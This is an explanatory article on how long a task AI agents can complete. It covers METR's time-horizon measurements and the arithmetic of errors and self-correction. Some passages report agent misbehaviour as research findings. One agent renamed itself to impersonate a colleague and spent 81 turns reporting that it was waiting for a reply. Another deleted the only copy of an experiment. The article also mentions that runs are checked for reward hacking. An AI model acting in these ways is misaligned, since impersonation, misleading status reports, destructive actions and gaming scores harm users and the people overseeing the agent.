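# How long a task language models can complete, and what self-correction contributes

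## What counts as a long task and what self-correction means

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools, receives the results and acts again, in a loop. Agents write and repair programs, search the web and run experiments, and the tasks they can finish have become much longer within a few years. Task length is usually measured by the time a skilled person would need for the same task. By that measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-2, a model from 2019, at tasks of about two seconds and o3, from April 2025, at tasks of nearly two hours. An agent can complete longer tasks by making fewer errors or by self-correction, which means noticing its errors and repairing them before they spoil the result.

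### A debugging job, step by step

Kwa and colleagues describe an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that had to debug a small amount of Python code. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instructions to the final submission. The model reads the instructions and replies with a command. The surrounding software executes the command on a computer and returns whatever the computer printed, error messages included, and the model reads that and writes its next command. One such tool call is a *step*. (In experiments without tools, a step can be a single update in a long calculation.)

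In this run, the model first put new code in the wrong place. It then tried several times to insert the code into the right file with sed, a command-line text editing tool, but ran into indentation errors and duplicated methods (named blocks of code). It tried to delete both copies and add one correct version. When that didn't fix the problems, it rewrote the whole file, which worked. On the same task, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash, made many attempts to fix the resulting syntax errors, and gave up. An agent in this setup works until it submits its answer or reaches a usage limit, and a program then scores the result.

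*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At every call, Codex sends the model the whole history of instructions, commands and results. Models read and write text as *tokens*, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including its own output. A job with hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the full history with a shorter list of items, and continues. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, notes that summarizing or discarding earlier material carries some risk to correctness. An agent may well repeat failed attempts that are no longer in its context.

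The *scaffold*, also called a "harness," is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory, budgets and loop. Kwa and colleagues ran Claude in a plain scaffold that executed one command at a time, but they used a more elaborate one, Triframe, for OpenAI's o1. In Triframe, the model proposes six commands at each step and scores each one twice, and the scaffold executes the command with the highest average score. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. An agent's result therefore measures the model and scaffold together, which is how Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines agent evaluation.

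### Four measures of length

People call a task or a run "long" on at least four grounds, and a run that is long on one can be short on another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner," sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only two of those actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

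*Human time* is how long a person takes to complete a task, regardless of how an agent performs on it. Among the tasks Kwa and colleagues used, picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a trade-testing program with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The figure depends on who does the work. METR mostly times professionals with an average of about five years' experience and little or no knowledge of the project. One real repair in METR's code took the maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and less for someone who already knows the code.

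According to METR, an agent's *running time* on tasks it completes is typically several times shorter than a person's, largely because the agent takes fewer actions. It often writes code in one go and has less to look up.

The *number of steps* depends on the agent as well as the task. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number a task requires from the number an agent actually takes, since repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. A high count can therefore be a sign of trouble. The count is also a poor substitute for human time, and *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by a co-author of the time-horizon paper, cautions against treating the two as proportional.

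Finally, *tokens* measure how much text passes through the model. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that Wang and colleagues cite, exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple. Chen and colleagues point out that a scaffold that summarizes aggressively can keep the context short over many steps, so a large token total does not imply a large context window.

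METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people, or a thousand parallel calls to a model, could finish them in an hour. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Because later steps depend on earlier ones, a wrong belief about where a bug is can waste every hour that follows unless somebody notices it, whereas a wrong answer to one math problem doesn't affect the next.

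### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

An agent's *time horizon* is the human time at which its past results predict success at a stated rate. At the 50% horizon the prediction is one success in two attempts, and at the 80% horizon it is four in five. METR reads both values off a curve fitted to the agent's results on tasks of known human time. The 80% horizon is the shorter of the two, by a factor of four to six for the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and revised estimates from METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. (In the vocabulary of Chen and colleagues, plain "horizon" means the number of decisions a task requires. That is a property of the task, while a time horizon belongs to an agent.)

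A two-hour time horizon describes how demanding the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended. The agent may need only a fraction of the two hours to finish one. A long running time is also no evidence of a long horizon, since the agent that was waiting for Alex Turner could have waited all day without making progress.

One also can't rely on a model to complete every task below its horizon. In a METR note on the measure's limits (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average over tasks that vary in difficulty for the model, for reasons that human time does not capture. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and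 three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Kinds of self-correction

*Self-correction* means that a model finds and fixes an error in its own earlier work. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that researchers used the term both for models that revise an answer unaided and for systems that rely on search engines or code interpreters. Their own definition allows outside tools but requires revision, so sampling ten answers and taking the most common one does not qualify.

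Self-correction requires a model to detect an error and then repair it, and the model can fail at either. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) separates the two skills in the format of a model's reasoning, where each step can be an ordinary solution step, a signal that the previous step is wrong, or a corrected version of the wrong step. Training both skills at once is difficult because mistakes in judging a step and mistakes in rewriting it may compound.

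*Object-level correction* repairs a single wrong step, such as a bug or a miscalculation. Claude attempted this when it tried to remove the duplicated methods. *Meta-level correction* means noticing that a plan, an assumption or a method is failing, and changing it. Claude did this when it stopped patching the file and rewrote it.

The vocabulary comes from psychology, where Nelson and Narens described a meta level that monitors an object level and intervenes in it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) applies this scheme to agents, with a monitor that observes the progress of the whole run and a controller that intervenes when the monitor signals a problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible interventions, including switching strategy, checking an intermediate result, asking for help and stopping. An agent can also monitor without control, as when it writes that its edits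 keep failing and then sends another edit of the same sort. The Alex Turner run shows why the meta level matters in long tasks. During those 81 turns, the agent needed to correct its belief that Alex had received the question, rather than a failing command.

Self-correction also differs in where the model gets its information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used the term *intrinsic self-correction* for cases where a model relies only on its own abilities. In their experiments, a model answered a grade-school math problem, reviewed its answer on request, and then answered again, without receiving any new information about the problem. *External feedback* is information from outside the model about whether its work is right. In the debugging run, for example, Python detected the indentation errors and the model had to work out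 what to do about them.

Experiments on self-correction can include external feedback without anyone noticing. Some earlier studies let a model revise its answers but used the answer key to decide when to stop. This gave the model information about whether its answer was right and kept it from changing correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that the reported improvements vanished when they stopped using the answer key.

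Both object-level and meta-level corrections can be either intrinsic or prompted by external feedback. A model that rereads its arithmetic and fixes a wrong digit makes an intrinsic object-level correction, while Claude's decision to rewrite the file was a meta-level correction prompted by external feedback. Agents seldom work in the purely intrinsic setting, because nearly every step returns some output from the computer. Cases in between are common. When an agent writes a test for its own program and runs it, the result is external feedback, but the idea of testing came from the model.

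### Fewer errors or better recovery

Kwa and colleagues list greater reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main drivers of growth in time horizons, along with better reasoning and tool use. They do not estimate how much of the growth comes from models making fewer errors and how much from models recovering better from the errors they make.

Success rates alone don't show how much of an agent's success comes from avoiding mistakes and how much from correcting them. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, so a flawless run and a run with a dozen repaired mistakes can get the same score. Every measured horizon is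 in this sense an *effective time horizon*, meaning the task length an agent completes at a stated success rate when its own recoveries within the run are counted.

Whether the growth in task length comes from correcting mistakes or from making fewer of them matters in practice, because recovery often depends on feedback. Kwa and colleagues observed that all the models they tested often had difficulty telling whether a solution was correct when they had no unit tests or other easy way to check. If much of the growth comes from reading error messages and trying again, horizons should be shorter in work that doesn't produce such messages. Growth that came from making fewer mistakes would carry over to that work more easily.

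The line between the two explanations is also somewhat arbitrary. In Triframe, a bad command that the model scores low is never executed, so it doesn't become an error in the run. Someone who counts executed commands would conclude that the agent made fewer errors, while someone who reads the six proposals would see the model catch its own mistake.

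## How errors and corrections add up over many steps

### When every step has to be right

Suppose a task takes n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at any other, the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, it completes about 90% of 10-step tasks but only about 37% of 100-step tasks.

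The same reasoning gives the length of task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) contains the published version of the formula, where ln is the natural logarithm:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 can complete about 69 steps at a 50% success rate, while p = 0.999 gives about 693. The difference between 99% and 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it is a tenfold drop in the error rate. When errors are rare, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If three successive models had error rates of 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%, the gains in accuracy would shrink while the length grew from 69 steps to 138 and then 277. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this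 point to argue that slowing progress on short tests need not mean slowing progress overall.

Requiring a higher success rate greatly shortens the tasks an agent can complete. With 99% accuracy per step, an agent can complete 22 steps at 80% success but only two at 98%, the level that Thomas Kwa mentioned for work where mistakes are expensive. For any p, the 50% length is about 3.1 times the 80% length. Kwa and colleagues measured a factor of four to six, so the simplest model doesn't fit their data well. The mismatch doesn't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on, because differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curve, as Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

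### LeCun's compounding argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic to argue that current language models are "doomed." These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce one token at a time, each based on the text so far. LeCun takes e to be the probability that any one token moves the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Training can lower e but can't eliminate it. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the argument in September 2025 and described the problem on a slide as "not fixable (without a major redesign)." He favors systems that search for a good answer in an internal representation, then turn it into text.

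In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun acknowledges a weakness in his argument, calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption." Fridman asked whether the truth in the training data would pull a model back towards correct answers. LeCun replied that training can cover most of the questions people actually ask, but only a tiny part of all possible prompts.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three conditions for it: the error rate e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers. Under those conditions, half of all answers would be wrong after about 70 tokens if e were 1%, and after about 700 if e were 0.1%. Models regularly write correct programs much longer than 700 tokens, so either e is far below 0.1% or many wrong tokens do no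 lasting harm.

A model can write a wrong line and then replace it. The formula allows for this if a token counts as leaving the set of correct answers only when no later text can fix it. But e is then lower than the model's error rate, and it falls as the model gets better at correcting itself. LeCun's argument gives no reason to think that this e is large enough to matter for outputs of the length people care about.

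The error rate also doesn't have to be constant. Wang and colleagues give a general formula that uses the *hazard*, the chance that a run fails at a given step if it hasn't failed already. The chance of getting through n steps is the product of (1 − hazard) over all of them, which need not approach zero as n grows. If the hazard were 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the chance of success would stay above one half however long the task was. LeCun's conclusion holds only if the hazard doesn't fall this quickly.

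Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, offer a reason why it might. They cite a study in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. In their model, these *key tokens* have a high error rate, while errors in the remaining tokens become negligible as context accumulates. Their published formula for n tokens, of which k are key tokens, is:

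probability correct ≈ (1 − key error rate)ᵏ × (1 − other error rate)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens. If each key token has a 1% chance of being wrong and the other tokens are never wrong, the answer is correct 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had the 1% error rate, it would be correct less than once in 20,000 attempts.

If key tokens remain 9% of the text, however, success still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Success then declines as a power of n if that number grows with the logarithm of n, and stops declining if the number stops growing. They describe the model as a synthesis of other findings, and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. For agents, a fixed number of key decisions seems unlikely,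 because each repair to a complex system can reveal new problems.

### Whether errors are independent and final

Agents are more likely to make an error right after making another. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, compared consecutive steps in software engineering runs. The next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one.

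*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes from such correlations that long tasks are exponentially harder than the independent model predicts. But its formula for the chance of failure grows without limit as tasks lengthen, so it can't give a valid probability for long tasks. Clustered errors can even raise the success rate. If half of an agent's runs contain no errors and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step, the average is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Long tasks become harder than the independent model predicts when the error rate rises during a run, which correlation alone doesn't imply.

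*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides some evidence of such a rise. It tested nine models, mostly small or old ones, on artificial tasks of different lengths. The pⁿ formula fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. On one task that required tool calls, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps. A constant error rate would imply 76% success at 16 steps, but the model achieved 13%.

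*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks drops sharply at lengths of roughly 10 to 300, far too short to fill a context window. It explains the drop with a statistical model in which errors at different positions reinforce each other. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), who also studied repetitive tasks, propose in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small inaccuracies inside the model accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula, which has two adjustable quantities, closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on most of the tasks they tried, including arithmetic. LeCun's pessimism is best supported on tasks like these, where one error makes the result wrong and nothing prompts the model to check its earlier steps.

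Agents often recover from their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered on their own from 66 of 201 errors in web tasks, or about a third. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs with a mistake. The no-recovery assumption is therefore wrong, but an agent's first mistake is still a serious threat to its run.

### Repairing bad steps and spoiling good ones

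A simple formula shows what correction can add. It is an illustration, not a published law of agent behavior. Suppose an agent checks each step before starting the next. It makes errors at rate e and repairs a share c of them, but also spoils a share f of the steps that were right. The effective error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The error rate per step after checking is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, where the first term counts errors that survive the check and the second counts good steps that the agent spoils. One minus this rate replaces p in the length formula. The results below use e = 1%.

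| Share of errors repaired (c) | Share of good steps spoiled (f) | Effective error rate | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.000% | 69 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.100% | 693 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.199% | 348 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.595% | 116 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.505% | 137 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.991% | 70 |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors can complete a task ten times as long, but only if it doesn't spoil good steps. Spoiling 0.5% of them cuts the length from 693 steps to 116, and spoiling slightly more than 0.9% cancels the benefit. The spoiling rate has such a large effect because there are 99 good steps for every bad one. As the row for 99% repair shows, an agent that spoils 0.5% of its good steps gains little from repairing more errors.

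*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two rates in an equation for the accuracy of a model that revises a single answer several times. For one round of revision on a single step, the equation is the formula above. After many rounds, accuracy approaches c / (c + f), regardless of where it started. For a model that fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, this limit is 86%, so revision helps if its first answers are 70% accurate but makes them worse if they are 95% accurate.

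Yang and colleagues tested the equation on eight models and eight datasets, without external feedback. They measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, which closely matched the results. A perfect check on right answers makes f zero and raises the ceiling to 100%. The answer keys in the studies that Huang and colleagues criticized had this effect.

The ceiling also limits what an agent can gain by checking the same step repeatedly. With c at 90% and f at 0.5%, endless checking raises the 50% length only from 116 steps to about 125. Checking less often can raise it more. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) models work as segments with a check after each, and counts a botched repair as a failure to repair. If an agent with the same two rates checked once every ten steps, its 50% length would be about 490 steps, because it would have fewer chances to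 spoil good work. This figure is also illustrative, and it assumes that the agent finds errors in a block of ten steps as reliably as in one, which may be too optimistic.

### Errors that cannot be undone

An agent can reverse a bad edit to a file, but it can't unsend an email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by how hard they are to undo. Some actions change nothing, and others can be reversed exactly. An agent can make up for a third kind only with extra work, such as sending a correction, and it can't make up for the fourth kind at all.

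Suppose a share u of errors can't be repaired. The effective error rate then can't fall below e × u, even if the agent fixes every other error and never spoils a good step. In this illustration, correction can lengthen the task by a factor of at most about 1/u. If one error in five can't be repaired, an agent with a 1% error rate can go from 69 steps to at most about 346, however well it detects and repairs the other errors.

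The limit applies to repair after an action has taken effect. *Revisable by Design* argues that a better model can't make such an action easier to undo, but better tools can, for instance by adding ways to reverse actions or by postponing irreversible ones. An agent can also check a command before running it, as Triframe does by scoring proposed commands, or copy a file before deleting it. These precautions reduce e or u, which later correction can't do.

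An irreversible error affects a time horizon only if it causes the task to fail. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still counted as solved.

### Late detection and limited budgets

An error often becomes harder to repair the longer it goes unnoticed, because later steps build on it. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. When they raise a contaminated run's chance of recovering from zero to 25% per step, the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps rises from about 10% to about 60%, and the number of steps before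 half the runs have failed rises from 44 to 153.

In this model, which uses invented probabilities, the share of errors an agent repairs depends on its speed as well as its skill. With a 25% chance of recovery and a 5% chance of permanent failure at each step, the agent eventually repairs 83% of its errors. If it notices problems more slowly and its chance of recovery drops to 5% per step, it repairs half.

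In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and a visible symptom was 67% of the run. *When to Intervene?* reports a median of two steps from error to recovery. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues selected failed runs, while the two-step figure covers only errors that agents repaired. Quick detection may be a large part of why agents recover from some errors and not others, although easy errors are probably also quicker to notice.

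Slow detection also uses up an agent's step budget. An agent with a 1% error rate per step makes about one error in a 100-step task. If it notices the error at once and the repair takes two extra steps, the task takes 102 steps. If it makes the error at step 18, notices only at step 85 and has to redo everything from step 18 onwards, the task takes 168 steps, provided it makes no new error after going back. There is a 57% chance that it will make one. The agent needs far more steps if errors appear only at the end and each failure means starting over. A 693-step task would then take more than 1,000 attempts on average, or about 730,000 steps, whereas an agent that repaired each error immediately would need about 14 extra steps.

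*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that a run reaches a correct answer within a set number of steps. The formula treats the run as a series of moves between states, such as reasoning and calling a tool. Comparing this probability with the probability when there is no step limit separates runs that needed more steps from runs that would have failed anyway.

### When the plan is wrong

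The calculations so far treat an error as a mistake at one step, but a wrong plan makes many later steps fail together. If an agent is looking for a bug in the wrong file, checking its edits one by one won't help, because each edit does what the plan requires.

Suppose that 30% of runs fail because the agent starts with a wrong plan and never revises it, and that the other runs have an effective error rate of 0.1% per step. The 50% length is then about 336 steps, compared with 693 if no runs started with a wrong plan. There is no 80% length, since even very short tasks succeed only 70% of the time. Perfect object-level correction wouldn't raise that 70%. If the agent noticed and replaced half of its wrong plans without using extra steps, success on short tasks would rise to 85%, and the 80% length would be about 61 steps.

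Real runs suggest that wrong plans are common. Rahman and colleagues found that the first mistake was in reasoning or planning in 46% of the runs that went wrong. Wang and colleagues asked whether restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to save the run. The answer was yes in 35 of 95 cases. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A language model made these judgments, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is large.

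Starting again, or taking a vote among several attempts, also helps little if every attempt follows the same wrong plan. Repeating the same plan may help explain why METR's GPT-5 agent either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks near its time horizon. If its errors had been independent from one attempt to the next, its results would have been mixed far more often. But the agent would also fail every time on a task that was too hard for it, so repeated failure alone doesn't show that it could have found a better plan.

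## The growth of time horizons on tasks timed with humans

Calculating an agent's success from its errors per step requires probabilities that researchers have rarely measured on real tasks, but estimating a time horizon requires only a set of tasks, the time people need for each one, and a record of which ones the agent completes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, publishes the best-known estimates, which have risen from two seconds for GPT-2 to about a working week for the strongest models of late 2026.

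### Timing people and running agents

Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the method in March 2025, used 170 tasks from three sources. They wrote 66 of them, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), to measure models from before 2023. Each is a single step of a programmer's work and takes a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. For example, finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, including working out the conversion from examples.

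METR timed the tasks by paying professionals to attempt them as quickly as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one slow person affects less than the ordinary average. For times of 30 minutes, one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes and the ordinary average is 110. Researchers estimated rather than measured the times of 21 HCAST tasks.

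Each agent then attempted every task about eight times. (METR now uses six runs, after trying the model on a separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures.) Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a numerical score, the agent must reach a threshold that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's reviewers also check runs for *reward hacking*, which means passing a task's scoring without doing the intended work, and change the score if necessary.

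Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks. If every task counted equally, an agent that was good at one large family would get too high a score. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times as much.

The last step is to fit a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer. With t for a task's human time, it can be written as:

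probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit chooses two numbers for each agent, h and β. The 50% time horizon is h, since the formula gives one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Psychologists use similar curves in *item response theory*, which infers the difficulty of a test question from people's answers. Kwa and colleagues instead base difficulty on how long tasks take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, partly supports this choice. It found that the logarithm of human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, although the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

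### One fit with numbers

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks eight times each. It succeeds seven times on a ten-minute task, five times on a one-hour task and twice on an eight-hour task. The fitted values of h and β are those that make these results most probable. Without the weights, h is about 117 minutes and β is about 0.78.

| Human time | Observed success | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
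| 10 minutes | 87.5% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 62.5% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 25% |

The 50% horizon is therefore 117 minutes. At the 80% horizon, the agent succeeds four times for every failure, so (h/t)^β must equal 4, which happens at about 20 minutes. None of the three tasks takes 20 or 117 minutes, so both horizons are interpolated from the curve.

Real figures are similar. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's original results for GPT-5, which were a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Its 98% horizon would be about 70 seconds, but that figure deserves little trust. Kwa and colleagues say their data can't support confident estimates at very high success rates, and METR says a 99% horizon would be much more sensitive to broken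 tasks and choices of method.

Kwa and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. They draw task families at random from their own data, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and the same item can be drawn more than once. They repeat the draw 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. The intervals for single models are wide, mostly because tasks that take humans the same time differ greatly in difficulty for models. A set of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon but has less effect on the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any one horizon.

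### From two seconds to 16 hours

The growth rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. In the original study, o3's horizon of 110 minutes was 3,300 times as long as GPT-2's, which is nearly 12 doublings in about six years. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

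The tasks soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. When an agent succeeds on almost every task, there are too few failures to determine the upper end of the curve. In January 2026 METR therefore released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had human timings for only five of the 31.

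The new suite made growth look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Much of the change came from measuring the same models again. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to three hours and 34 minutes. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also moved its tests to new software, which had a smaller effect.

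On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following a small number of results too closely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimates as they stood a month later. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

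The result surprised people who followed the measurements closely. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had recently forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she noted that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours.

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on May 8 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Faster Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the model's result as roughly 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as four hours.

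| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | METR |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
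| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | roughly 16 hours | Faster Please |

METR's figures in this table are from January 2026, before the correction, and Lee's are from after it, so small differences between neighboring rows mean little.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next revision on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. The new suite, TH2, includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the earlier suites. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Time horizons at the frontier were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

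The work week is the time a task takes a person, not the time the model runs. If a work week is 40 hours and the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, the model would complete 80% of tasks only up to a length of about seven to ten hours.

The full title of the update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure," and the cost of human timings is one likely reason. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. At that rate, getting three successful timings of a 40-hour task would take about six attempts, or up to 240 hours of skilled work. Estimating the time instead saves money but makes the measure of task length less certain.

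METR also tested whether models can do work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

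These results fit a common explanation for the growth in horizons, which is that models are trained with *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. If the explanation is right, models would improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, which make up most of METR's suites.

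They also fit the idea that much of agents' success depends on external feedback, since a pointless evaluation produces no error message. But the two tasks don't show which explanation is right. A model might fail to detect that its design is poor, or it might detect this but be unable to produce a better one. METR's researchers are also hard to satisfy because they know which evaluations they already have and which they need, so a skilled newcomer might struggle too.

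Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The judgment results have no time horizon, so they can't be placed on the same curve as the software tasks. They show a weakness as of November 2026, and only repeated tests can show how quickly models are overcoming it.

### Horizons on other kinds of work

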